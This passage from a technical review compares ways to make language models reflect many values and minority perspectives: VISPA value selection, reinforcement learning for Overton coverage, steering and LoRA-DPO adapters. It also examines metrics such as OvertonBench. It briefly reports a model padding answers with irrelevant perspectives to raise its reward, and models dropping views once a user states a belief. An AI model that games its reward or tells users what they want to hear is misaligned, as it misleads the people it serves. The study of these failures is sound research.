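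The distinctness reward limits repetition, but a model can still raise its reward by listing many different perspectives, because irrelevant ones are not penalized if they are distinct. One printed answer, about playing video games when there is no work to do, lists ten perspectives for a situation with five references. One of them, a right to privacy, seems far-fetched. Two others, happiness and the duty to self-care, make nearly the same point about enjoyment and relaxation, so some repetition remains. The summaries average 327 tokens for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 897 for prompted GPT-OSS-20B, but this figure leaves out the list that the model writes first. A penalty for perspectives that match no reference would discourage padding, but it would also penalize reasonable views that the references omit.

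The steps in the coverage reward create a problem for minority views in particular. Because 80% coverage earns the maximum, a model can omit one of five reference perspectives, or two of ten, without losing any reward. The reward doesn't depend on which perspectives the model omits, and these will probably be the rarest or the hardest to express. A developer could require certain perspectives for full reward, or give more weight to those the model usually misses.

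OP-GRPO also fixes the set of reference perspectives at training time. The model learns from views that GPT-4 and Qwen3-14B identified as relevant, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these views may favour majority groups. If people later raise a new objection to a vaccine, training will not have rewarded the model for mentioning it. The developer would have to write new references, ideally with the people who hold the view, and retrain the model.

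## Deciding between selection at inference time and fine-tuning

Selection and fine-tuning can be combined. Selection determines which values an answer should express, and a separate method then makes the model express them. VISPA uses activation steering for this, but a prompt or a trained adapter could also work. In the closest published comparison, Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave all three methods the same selected values and measured how well the answers fitted individual people.

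### Scenarios and people

Poole and Jahanbakhsh built 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict. For each one, they took two values from different parts of Schwartz's theory, and a language model wrote a first-person story ending in an open question. In one story, the narrator has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but delivers medication to three elderly neighbours who depend on these deliveries, and has a sister with newborn twins. The model also wrote a short answer for each side. They kept only scenarios in which judge models found a real conflict and two defensible sides.

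The value profiles came from 959 US respondents. Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked 152 of them that differed as much as possible, with eight profiles for each of the 19 values, all from people who ranked that value first. This sample covers rare priorities well, but its average doesn't represent the American public, because people who put dominance first count as much as people who put caring first.

The final test paired every profile with 132 held-out scenarios, giving 20,064 answers for each personalised condition. The unmodified model answered each scenario ten times.

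### A prompt, a vector or an adapter for the same values

The selection formula, which weights a person's priorities by relevance, supplied the two target values. The targeted prompt defines these values, tells the model that the person holds them strongly, and names relevant values to rank lower.

For steering, Poole and Jahanbakhsh used PCA to compute a vector for each value and added both target vectors in the middle layers. They chose the strength and layers by searching on 132 other scenarios, weighting value expression and logical quality equally.

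The fine-tuning approach used one LoRA adapter per value, trained with DPO on about 137 pairs of answers. Each pair came from a scenario in which one side's answer strongly expressed the value and the other side's didn't, and DPO treated the first as the preferred answer. Adapters trained on the original short answers wrote advice too brief to deal with the trade-offs, so GPT-4o expanded both answers in each pair into full responses.

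If $W$ is a frozen weight matrix and $x$ its input, the adapter for value $v$ changes the output to

$$Wx+\frac{32}{16}\,B_vA_v\,x,$$

where $A_v$ and $B_v$ are small trained matrices of rank 16, and 32 is a scaling constant. Poole and Jahanbakhsh adapted four attention matrices per layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to about 13.6 million trained weights per value, or 0.17% of the model. A fixed steering vector adds the same push to every token, whereas the adapter's contribution depends on $x$. That flexibility may help the adapter, though the experiment doesn't test it. When a person has two target values, the method combines their adapters linearly, so conflicting adapters could interfere with each other just as vectors can.

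### Scores for every condition

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value on a scale from 1 to 6. The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the person's ranking of the relevant values and the ranking in the answer. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Take person A from the vaccination example, who ranks the four relevant values in the order personal security, freedom of action, security of society, caring. Suppose the answer puts freedom first and personal security second, with the other two in the right order. Two values are each one place off, so

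$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(1^2+1^2)}{4\,(4^2-1)}=0.8.$$

This answer follows the selection formula, which ranked freedom first because freedom is more relevant to the question. The correlation ignores degrees of relevance, so even an answer that follows the formula exactly can score below 1.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Condition | $\rho$ | JS divergence | Top-value overlap | Logic (1–5) |
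|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified model | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.224 | 3.995 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 0.172 | 0.224 | 3.953 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 0.337 | 3.637 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 0.348 | 3.811 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.322 | 3.460 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.377 | 0.139 | 0.335 | 3.699 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 | 0.402 | 3.163 |
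| LoRA-DPO and targeted prompt | **0.522** | **0.126** | **0.412** | 3.410 |

JS divergence compares how much the profile and the answer emphasize each value. These figures aren't comparable with VISPA's, because JS divergence is the square of JS distance and is calculated here for values instead of survey answers. Top-value overlap measures how well the person's highest relevant value matches the one the answer stresses most.

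Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, and ran the prompting conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model:

| Condition | Qwen $\rho$ | Qwen JS | Qwen logic | Gemini $\rho$ | Gemini JS | Gemini logic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified model | 0.096 | 0.185 | 4.074 | 0.064 | 0.193 | 4.032 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.083 | 0.187 | 4.010 | 0.067 | 0.186 | 4.044 |
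| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.399 | 0.146 | 2.903 | 0.214 | 0.171 | 3.725 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.541 | 0.128 | 3.488 | **0.354** | **0.152** | 3.667 |
| Steering | 0.343 | 0.153 | 3.239 | – | – | – |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.249 | 0.163 | 3.982 | – | – | – |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.543 | 0.133 | 2.744 | – | – | – |
| LoRA-DPO and targeted prompt | **0.593** | **0.124** | 3.301 | – | – | – |

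LoRA-DPO with the targeted prompt fits people best on both open models, but its advantage varies a lot. On Llama, the prompt, the vectors and the adapters do about equally well alone, and combining them helps considerably. On Qwen, the prompt alone reaches 0.541. Adding the adapters raises that by 0.052, while adding steering raises it by 0.002 and lowers the logic score by 0.744. Without the prompt, Qwen's adapters do worse than its steering vectors. Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't tune steering as thoroughly for Qwen, so more tuning may improve its results there.

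The adapters also had an advantage because they learned from full-length advice much like the advice in the test, while the steering vectors came from the short answers. The training and test scenarios came from the same generator and covered the same pairs of values. I expect the adapters' lead to shrink on questions that real users write, although nobody has measured this.

Telling the model a person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity barely changed the correlation compared with no personalisation. For steering answers to an individual, group membership looks like a poor substitute for asking what that person values.

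### How much of the gain comes from selection

The targeted prompt gives a higher correlation than the full profile, by 0.080 on Llama, 0.142 on Qwen and 0.140 on Gemini. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that focusing on relevant values works better than telling the model more about the person. But when they removed the clause about lower-priority values in a smaller test on Llama, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as the full profile's.

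So choosing two values to emphasise was no better than supplying all 19. The improvement on Llama came from also telling the model which relevant values to rank lower. This is still selection, because the clause lists only values relevant to the question. The full-profile prompt also marks low priorities, but it doesn't explicitly instruct the model to put some values ahead of others. Adding that instruction would show whether selection matters or a clear ranking is enough.

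The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of selection on steering and fine-tuning, because every steering and LoRA condition used the selected values. Unlike VISPA's ablation, it did not test random or fixed values. The design does isolate the effect of how a given selection is expressed. On Llama, adding adapters to the targeted prompt gained 0.150, nearly twice the gain from replacing the full profile with the targeted prompt. On Qwen, adding adapters gained only 0.052, while replacing the full profile gained 0.142.

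The measurement may also favour selection, because the same classifier chose the target values and determined which values counted in the score. An answer could therefore omit any concern the classifier missed without lowering its score.

In a check, 51 people rated answers from the unmodified model and from the targeted prompt on a six-point scale. The prompt raised their ratings of the target values from 4.44 to 4.62, a much smaller effect than the correlations might suggest, and hardly changed their ratings of other values. The participants didn't rate answers from steering or the adapters, so the ranking of the three approaches depends on GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings correlated at 0.48 with people's ratings.

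### The cost in logical quality

Stronger personalisation usually lowered the logic score, which measures whether an answer's reasons support its recommendation and address the main trade-off. In the residency scenario, Poole and Jahanbakhsh show answers for a person who prioritises achievement, self-direction and resources. Both answers recommend the residency. The one produced with steering and the prompt confuses the two options, warning that staying with the residency could mean missing the chance to create something important. The one produced with the adapters and the prompt suggests delegating the person's commitments at home.

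Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge model scores self-interested advice lower partly because of the values it expresses. Under the targeted prompt alone, answers about personally focused values scored 3.68, compared with 3.86 for socially focused ones. In their study, 52 people also rated a sample of the answers. These raters scored the adapters with the prompt only 0.22 points below the unmodified model, whereas the judge scored them 0.56 points below it on the same sample.

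I find this only partly reassuring. When two people rated the same answer, they barely agreed beyond chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.10. The raters also didn't score any steered answers, which had the lowest logic scores. On Qwen, steering with the prompt had an average logic score of 2.744, below the rubric's threshold of 3 for an adequate answer.

### People who rank self-enhancement highest

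Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that self-enhancement values, such as achievement and power, are the hardest to steer towards. The correlations for Qwen show where the difficulty lies. Each row covers the eight profiles with that value as top priority:

| Top priority | Unmodified | Full profile | Targeted prompt | LoRA-DPO and targeted prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
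| Resources | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Caring | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Universal concern | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The best method improves the fit more for people who prioritise dominance (a gain of 0.56) or resources (0.61) than for people who prioritise caring (0.44) or universal concern (0.51). The first two groups still end up with a worse fit because they start with lower scores. People who prioritise achievement also end up with a low score, but they gain only 0.39.

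Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the model's ordinary alignment favours cautious, prosocial advice, which would explain the low starting point. The targeted prompt especially helps people who prioritise dominance, raising their correlation by 0.28 over the full profile. Perhaps the model gives its usual advice when dominance is just one value in a long list, and needs an explicit instruction to rank other values lower. With eight profiles per group, the exact differences are uncertain, but a developer who looked only at the overall average would miss the pattern.

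### Fitting one person and covering many views

These results apply to steerable mode. The prompts in every condition required the model to take a clear side and forbade it to call both options equally good, so the scores don't measure how many views an answer covers. The people whose profiles Poole and Jahanbakhsh used didn't judge the resulting advice, so a higher correlation doesn't show that they would find the advice more useful.

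Zheng and colleagues test VISPA in Overton mode, but the only fine-tuned models they compare it with are Modular Pluralism's community models. Those models weren't trained on the values in VISPA's pool or on answers that combine several perspectives. VISPA's higher scores therefore don't show that inference-time selection beats fine-tuning in general.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains a model for Overton coverage, but compares it with prompting and Modular Pluralism, not VISPA. There seems to be no published test of VISPA against such a model, though a limited search could easily have missed one. VISPA and the trained model both beat Modular Pluralism, but these results don't show which of the two is better because the evaluations use different questions, aggregators and NLI models.

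A fair comparison of the two approaches would start from the same base model, include a prompting baseline and use human-written opinions as references. VITAL alone wouldn't be enough, because its Overton references come from the same collection as the trained model's data.

### Running time and a break-even point

VISPA's selection step takes 6.6 seconds on a CPU. Generating its six comments on an Nvidia V100, an older GPU, takes 37 seconds with LLaMA2-7B or 46 seconds with LLaMA3-8B.

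A trained model spends its extra computation before anyone asks a question. If training takes $C$ GPU-hours and VISPA adds $t$ GPU-seconds per query, the two costs are equal after

$$N=\frac{3600\,C}{t}$$

queries. For an illustrative training run of 100 GPU-hours, $N$ is about 7,800 with LLaMA3-8B and 9,700 with LLaMA2-7B. A service that runs VISPA on 1,000 questions a day would pass this point in eight to ten days.

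The 100 hours are an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower or higher. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report about 24 GPU-hours and 900 US dollars for their experiments. If the GPUs were comparable, that GPU time would cover only 1,900 to 2,300 VISPA queries. But their adapters produce an answer that suits one person, not an Overton answer. Reinforcement learning for coverage must generate several responses to each of thousands of situations, and could take far more GPU time. The calculation also leaves out data preparation and assumes that the final answer takes the same GPU time in both systems. Processing many queries together would reduce VISPA's GPU time per query and raise the break-even point.

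A gate like ConVA's, sending only value-laden questions to VISPA, could save more computing time than any of these adjustments. In 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 requests for personal advice. Of these, 23 (0.23% of all the requests) involved a conflict between values. Generating six comments per request with LLaMA3-8B would take about 12,800 GPU-hours for a million requests, but only about 29 if the gate passed 0.23% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the count excludes conflicts that arise outside personal advice or later in a conversation. The gate would also have to identify the value-laden questions correctly.

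In steerable mode, the relevant comparison is usually with a prompt. Any speed advantage over a prompt can't justify training adapters, particularly since the best condition uses both an adapter and a prompt. The better fit has to justify the training, and the improvement in fit was large on Llama and small on Qwen.

### Adding values and obtaining data

With prompting, adding a new value takes only a definition. VISPA needs new pairs, probes and a target confidence, while a LoRA-DPO adapter needs pairs, preferably of full-length answers, and a training run. In both cases, the existing vectors or adapters stay the same. But if a system selects a fixed number of values, the new value can displace an old one, so the developer has to test the selector again. For example, adding privacy to VISPA's pool could displace self-direction from the top six for some medical questions.

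Adding a viewpoint to a single model trained for Overton coverage requires retraining the whole model and then checking that it still includes the earlier viewpoints.

Steering and per-value adapters can both learn from synthetic pairs, so neither requires a large set of human preferences. Personalisation requires a profile of the user, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that using one responsibly requires informed, revocable consent. They also warn that advice matched to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, which someone could exploit.

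Training for Overton coverage needs more data and an accurate way to score coverage. When Fu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-3B without their matcher's fine-tuned embedding model, the NLI score on situations with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 42.0. It fell to 39.4 without one-to-one matching. The model learns any mistakes in the reward during training, whereas a developer can correct VISPA's selector without changing the model that writes the comments.

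### Access, auditing and stability

Steering requires access to activations, and training an adapter requires access to the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. In VISPA, only the model that writes the comments has to be open. Targeted prompting works with any model, as the Gemini results show.

VISPA should be the easiest to audit, because a developer can log the selected values, their relevance scores and all six comments. If the final answer lacks a view, the developer can check whether it was missing from the comments or was lost in the summary. With per-value adapters, a developer can log which adapters were active, but there are no separate drafts to inspect. The model that Fu and colleagues trained lists perspectives before writing the summary, so a developer can see what the summary left out, but not why the model never considered a particular view. These are judgements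 about the designs, not findings from tests with auditors.

Steering looks the least stable when the model changes, because the vectors have to come from the new model and the Qwen results suggest that the settings need careful tuning each time. Changing VISPA's aggregator is easier. When Zheng and colleagues kept the same steered model but used newer aggregators, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, VISPA's coverage still exceeded that of each unmodified model.

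Adapters are also specific to one base model, so upgrading that model means retraining them. Fu and colleagues used the same reward settings for four models without retuning, which suggests that their training procedure transfers to new models better than the trained weights do. Between upgrades, a developer can freeze and test a trained model as one unit. VISPA has more parts to keep fixed, and its answers could change without warning if a provider updates a closed aggregator model.

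### A decision table

The choice depends on query volume relative to how often the values change. Inference-time selection can still suit a product with heavy traffic if its values change before the savings from fine-tuning cover the cost of each round of training. In the table, volume is "high" if total use would pass the break-even point, and values change "often" if a change usually comes before that point. Both measures should count only the questions that pass the gate.

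| Mode | Access to weights | Query volume | Values change | Starting point | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | Closed | Any | Any | Targeted prompt | Experiment: best fit on Gemini |
| Steerable | Open | Low | Any | Targeted prompt | Experiment for fit and logic; reasoning for cost |
| Steerable | Open | High | Often | Targeted prompt | Reasoning: avoids repeated training |
| Steerable | Open | High | Rarely | Targeted prompt with one LoRA-DPO adapter per value | Experiment for fit on two 8B models; reasoning for cost |
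| Overton | Closed final model | Any | Any | Prompt for several views; add VISPA comments from an open model if they improve coverage | Experiment for both parts; reasoning for the order |
| Overton | Open | Low | Any | VISPA, if it beats a good prompt | Experiment for coverage, with doubts about scoring; reasoning for cost |
| Overton | Open | High | Often | VISPA behind a gate | Reasoning: no test of the gate |
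| Overton | Open | High | Rarely | Model trained for Overton coverage | Experiment against prompting; reasoning against VISPA |
| Distributional | Open steered model and visible answer probabilities | Low | Any | VISPA, checked against survey data | Experiment against unmodified models; reasoning for cost |
| Distributional | Open steered model and visible answer probabilities | High | Often | VISPA with weights fitted to recent surveys | Reasoning |
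| Distributional | Open | High | Rarely | Fine-tuning on the population's survey answers | Reasoning |
| Distributional | Closed, with hidden probabilities | Low | Any | Repeated sampling, checked against survey data | Reasoning |

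## Checking whether minority perspectives are covered

Value coverage, steering accuracy and JS distance are all averages, so they can improve even if a system leaves out the same people every time. Before checking for this, a developer has to decide what counts as a minority perspective.

### Three meanings of "minority"

People use the phrase "minority perspective" for at least three things:

- A view that few people in a population hold. In most countries, the refusal of blood transfusions by Jehovah's Witnesses is an example.
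- The view of a marginalised group, meaning one with little influence over institutions and public debate. The group can be large, and many people outside it may share its view.
- A value that is rare in the text a model learned from. Millions of people in southern Africa know ubuntu well, but English-language text probably discusses it far less than utilitarianism.

A perspective can be a minority perspective in one sense and not in the others. Few people refuse blood transfusions, but medical ethics textbooks discuss the refusal at length, so a model may explain this view well. The model may explain ubuntu badly, even to people for whom ubuntu is ordinary.

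Each meaning of "minority" needs its own kind of evidence. A large enough survey can find rare views, but only about 20 of 1,000 respondents would hold a view with 2% support. To check a marginalised group's views, a developer has to recruit enough members to see where they disagree. For values that are rare in training data, the developer can test how well the model expresses them without steering.

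Being in the minority doesn't make a view reasonable, and an Overton answer may rightly leave some views out. The developer should decide which views to exclude before seeing the results, because any omission is easy to justify afterwards.

### Five places where a view can disappear

Suppose a user asks VISPA whether doctors should tell her grandmother that she has terminal cancer. Some families would expect relatives to hear the news first and decide together what the grandmother should know. An evaluation will find this view in the answer only if the pool contains a value close to it, the selector picks that value, the steered comment argues for the view, the aggregator keeps the argument, and the scoring model detects it.

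If the pool contains a suitable value, the chance of getting through the other four steps is

$$P=s\,f\,a\,d,$$

where $s$ is the chance that VISPA selects the value. The other three are the chances that the comment is faithful to the view, that the aggregator keeps it and that the scoring model detects it, each assuming that the previous steps succeeded. With invented values of 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, the result is 6.4%. A value that VISPA selects 90% of the time would reach 28.8% with the same comments, aggregator and scoring model. The formula leaves out views that the aggregator adds from its own knowledge.

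A developer who logs every step can estimate the four factors separately, and the fix depends on which factor is low. For example, a better summarising prompt can raise $a$, but it won't help if the selector never picks the view.

Steering toward VISPA's less Western values doesn't seem to damage the comments' fluency. Zheng and colleagues report gibberish rates of 3.1% for ubuntu, 2.1% for face and 1.9% for karma, compared with 10.6% for universalism. A fluent comment can still misrepresent ubuntu, and a reader would need to know ubuntu to notice.

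### Who has the authority to choose the pool

A view with no counterpart in the pool is lost before any of these steps, so much depends on who chose the pool and how. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, distinguishes first-order choices about how to define and measure the values a system will use from second-order choices about who has legitimate authority to make the first-order ones, and through what process.

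A talk by the same philosopher, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), lists the first-order choices in more detail. Developers decide what they mean by a value, which population to ask about its values, how to measure those values, and how to combine them when they conflict. After reviewing many projects on pluralistic alignment, Kasirzadeh found that these decisions looked somewhat random and rested on assumptions about legitimacy that the developers left implicit and rarely justified.

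Zheng and colleagues took the values in VISPA's pool from published research, which is a reasonable way to start, but they don't describe consulting the people whose values the pool is meant to represent. In the main text, their source for the four non-WEIRD values (face, honour, karma and spirituality) is a study of adolescents in North America. An appendix adds a study of university students in China and a review of cross-cultural research.

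Someone could object that somebody also has to choose the fair process for choosing values, so the question of authority never ends. Kasirzadeh accepts that no implementation of pluralism is uniquely correct, and proposes "value cards" that would document the choices at both levels. A card lets people who disagree with a choice see where to object, though it can't make the choice legitimate. For VISPA, it would record who picked the 31 values, whom they consulted and how someone can propose a new one.

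Kasirzadeh also warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to pluralism hides that a system promotes a single set of values. One way to check for this is to count how often a system uses the less familiar values in its pool.

### How often VISPA uses its non-WEIRD values

Zheng and colleagues publish the share of inputs for which each value is among the selected six. Adding up these shares shows how each source of values fares in the competition for places:

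| Source | Share of the pool (%) | Overton places (%) | Steerable places (%) | Distributional places (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Schwartz's values (10) | 32.3 | 35.6 | 31.8 | 20.7 |
| Cultural dimensions (6) | 19.4 | 12.8 | 14.5 | 19.2 |
| Moral theories (7) | 22.6 | 24.5 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| AI safety (4) | 12.9 | 22.6 | 26.9 | 36.5 |
| Non-WEIRD constructs (4) | 12.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.33 |

The pool has four AI safety values and four non-WEIRD values. VISPA selects the AI safety values five times as often as the non-WEIRD ones in Overton mode, and about 110 times as often in distributional mode. It selects harmfulness for 66% of Overton inputs and 49% of distributional inputs. Karma alone accounts for more than half of the non-WEIRD selections in Overton mode.

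VISPA selects Ubuntu, which the table lists as a moral theory, even less often than most of the non-WEIRD group. It selects Ubuntu for 0.73% of Overton inputs and for none of the distributional ones. Confucianism, also listed as a moral theory, is selected for 22% of Overton inputs, so a non-Western origin doesn't by itself prevent a value from being selected.

In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues wrote that no single value or category dominates selection. They removed that claim from the revised version but kept the table.

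The table's percentages in Overton mode change in steps of about 0.02 points, which implies roughly 4,800 situations. VITAL, the health dataset, has only 1,649, so the table probably combines it with the general datasets. If so, VISPA selected ubuntu for about 35 situations.

### Irrelevant or unrecognised?

A low selection rate may be correct. Many of the questions come from opinion polls, and karma is relevant to few of those questions. VISPA also selects deontology, a Western theory, for only 1.9% of Overton inputs. Selecting every value equally often would fill the answers with irrelevant considerations.

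The selector may also miss these values when they are relevant. In English, "face" usually means a part of the body, and "Ubuntu" is also the name of an operating system. The average relevance scores in Overton mode are 0.057 for face and 0.084 for ubuntu, compared with 0.252 for karma, whose English meaning is close to the intended one. A quick check would be to replace the names with short descriptions, such as "keeping the respect of other people", and run the selection again. If the rates rise sharply on the same questions, the names were part of the problem.

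A better test needs people who live by the value or know it well. They would read a sample of questions, without seeing VISPA's choices, and mark those to which the value is relevant. The developer then computes

$$\text{recall}_v=\frac{\text{questions where they find } v \text{ relevant and VISPA selects it}}{\text{questions where they find } v \text{ relevant}}.$$

Suppose annotators find ubuntu relevant to 30 of 300 questions and VISPA selects it for two of those 30, a recall of 7%. If recall for benevolence is 55%, VISPA is missing ubuntu where it is relevant, and the rarity of relevant questions can't fully explain how seldom it is selected. If the annotators find ubuntu relevant to only three questions, the benchmark has too few to test it, and they should write more.

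### What a good average can hide

Suppose a population splits 90/8/2 between three answers, and a model gives them probabilities of 92%, 8% and 0%. The JS distance is 0.10 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.084 with natural logarithms. Either value is better than VISPA's best average on VITAL, 0.183, even though the model never gives the answer that 2% of people hold.

The distance stays small because it compares each distribution with their midpoint. When a model drops a view with share $p$, the midpoint is $p/2$, so the population's share is exactly twice the midpoint however small $p$ is. With base-2 logarithms, the logarithm of 2 is 1, and the lost view contributes $p/2$ to the divergence. If the model gets everything else nearly right, then

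$$d_{JS}\approx\sqrt{p/2}.$$

For $p=0.02$ this gives 0.10. Zheng and colleagues probably used natural logarithms. If so, a model could on every question omit a view held by 9% of people and still match VISPA's best average.

The distance can even prefer the model that drops a view. A second model that answers 80/16/4 exaggerates both minorities but keeps them, and its base-2 distance is 0.12, worse than 0.10. A developer who cares about small groups should therefore also report

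$$r_{\min}=\min_y\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)},$$

where $P$ is the population's distribution and $Q$ the model's. It is 0 for the first model and 0.89 for the second. The ratio is noisy for rare answers. If 20 of 1,000 respondents chose an answer, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 3%, so the developer should combine similar questions or leave out answers with too few respondents.

### What the coverage score can't detect

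Value coverage gives each reference value equal weight, so a rare value on the list counts as much as a common one. Its weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the list, which can leave out views that people hold. Mentioning a view that isn't on the list doesn't change an answer's score.

Longer answers are also more likely to match a reference value by mistake. If each sentence had a 5% chance of a false match, a five-sentence answer would get credit for a missing value 23% of the time, and a 12-sentence answer 46% of the time. Those are roughly the lengths of the Modular Pluralism and plain-prompting answers that Shetty and colleagues compared. A developer can measure the false-match rate by scoring answers against reference values from unrelated questions.

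Coverage scores also depend on the NLI model, which may make more errors on some views than on others. One of the models used comes from research on checking facts against evidence, which is a different task from recognising an argument based on karma. One way to test the model would be to have people who hold each view write 50 sentences expressing it in their own words. If the model detects 80% of the sentences about autonomy but only 40% of those about ubuntu, equal scores would not show that the two views are covered equally well.

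A matching sentence also counts when the rest of the answer rejects it. For example, an answer could still get full credit for autonomy if one sentence says that people should decide for themselves what enters their bodies and the next three paragraphs argue against that view. VISPA's printed answer about masks treats autonomy in much the same way.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

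OvertonBench uses people's opinions instead of machine-written references. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a US-representative sample of 1,208 people, using 60 questions and answers from eight language models. They grouped the participants' opinions on each question into clusters. The OvertonScore is the share of those clusters that a model's response represents. The benchmark called OP-Bench in the work on Overton reinforcement learning appears to be an adapted version of OvertonBench.

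If three clusters contain 70%, 25% and 5% of the participants and a response represents only the first two, the response scores 0.67. A score weighted by population would be 0.95, which hides the omission.

The models' average OvertonScores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of a maximum of 1, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. The models therefore leave most clusters without an answer that represents them. Making answers politically neutral doesn't solve this, since *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which discusses these results, reports that the OvertonScore has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality.

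The study is less informative about very rare views. The participants gave 28,992 ratings, or 24 each, which would fit each person rating eight models on three questions. In that case, about 60 people answered each question, and there is a 30% chance that none of them holds a view shared by 2% of the population. A 95% chance of including at least one such person would take about 150 people per question. A developer concerned about a particular small group has to recruit extra members of that group instead of relying on a representative sample.

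Since human studies are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated judge, whose scores have a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human OvertonScores. That is good enough to compare models, but a judge that ranks models correctly overall can still be consistently wrong about one group's view.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) also starts with people's own words, splitting free-form answers from a crowd into separate claims and checking how many of them a model covers. Models covered the range of views less well after the user revealed a belief, which is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A developer should therefore ask each question with and without a stated belief, because a system may mention a minority view to a neutral user but omit it for someone who disagrees with it.

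### Covering the topics without covering the perspectives

An answer can mention every consideration that people raise and still combine them in only one way. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) used Goodreads book reviews to measure separately which considerations are mentioned and how they are combined.

The researchers picked 100 books with at least 1,500 reviews each. For every book, they split 1,000 human reviews into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings into "aspects", such as comments on the plot or on how long the author took to write it. They then grouped the reviews into five "perspectives" based on the aspects each review contained. They had language models write 100 reviews of each book, using either a plain prompt or a different persona for each review, and counted how many of the human aspects and perspectives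 appeared at least once.

| Model | Aspects, plain (%) | Aspects, personas (%) | Perspectives, plain (%) | Perspectives, personas (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.4 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 33.8 |
| OLMo2-1B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 |
| OLMo2-7B | 59.3 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.4 |

Gemini 2.5 with personas covered nearly every aspect but only a third of the perspectives, the lowest share of the five models, while held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. The rarer aspects were also underrepresented in the models' reviews, even when they appeared at least once.

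Some of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. The human comparison set had up to 500 reviews per book, and a larger set is more likely to include a rare perspective. Majer and colleagues also grouped the reviews by the number of sentences on each aspect, which could partly separate long reviews from short ones. If a model always writes reviews of similar length, its reviews would fall into few groups whatever perspectives they express. Repeating the analysis with proportions instead of counts would show whether review length contributes to the gap.

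A model can cover an aspect without expressing both sides of it. When the researchers checked the groups, they found a case in which sentences on the same topic had opposite sentiments.

VISPA's comments on masks give six reasons for one conclusion, the same pattern as in the book reviews, although book reviews differ greatly from moral questions. A developer should count both the reasons in the answers and the combinations of reasons and conclusions.

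### Can a language model count opinions?

Most of these checks rely on a language model to decide whether two passages express the same view. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability using 762 arguments for and against 100 controversial claims from the debate site Kialo. GPT-4o rewrote each argument in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. The researchers know which argument each rewrite came from, so they can build test questions without further annotation.

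In the first task, the model reads a paragraph made of several rewrites and counts the distinct opinions. The best of 12 models, QwQ-32B, got the exact number 36.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% for people. In 47 cases every model failed, and 71.5% of the answers in those cases were too high. The models apparently counted different wordings of one opinion as separate opinions.

The models did better at matching a rewrite to its original argument. The best accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 90.6% for people, and most errors confused one argument with another on the same side. The last task was to identify which side a mixed paragraph favours overall, and GPT-4o scored 76.4% and people 85.6%. Of the 34 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 20 conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other.

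In PERSPECTRA, Nie and colleagues test whether models understand a mixture of opinions, not whether an answer represents anyone, but their results are still a reason for caution about automated judges. A judge may count one argument made under four headings as four perspectives, or mistake a concession to a minority for support. GPT-4 favoured VISPA's answers more decisively than the human volunteers did, who more often called a tie with Ethos. Stronger models than those in PERSPECTRA are now available and may judge better, but a developer can only know by testing them on passages like these. People's score of 44% also suggests that the boundary between one opinion and two is often unclear, so small differences in the number of views should carry little weight.

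### When the worst-served group isn't a minority

Separate scores for each group can reveal gaps that nobody thought to look for. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) reports such scores for a method that helps a model answer as a given group would. A base model guesses the group's answers to a set of questions, and a search adjusts the guesses until each is as predictable as possible from the others. The final guesses serve as examples in the prompt, so the method needs no human labels.

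On OvertonBench's questions, an automated judge scored from 0 to 5 how well answers represented each political group:

| Group | Group named in the prompt | With inferred examples | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Democrats | 4.75 | 4.80 | 0.05 |
| Independents | 3.82 | 4.18 | 0.36 |
| Republicans | 2.80 | 3.88 | 1.08 |
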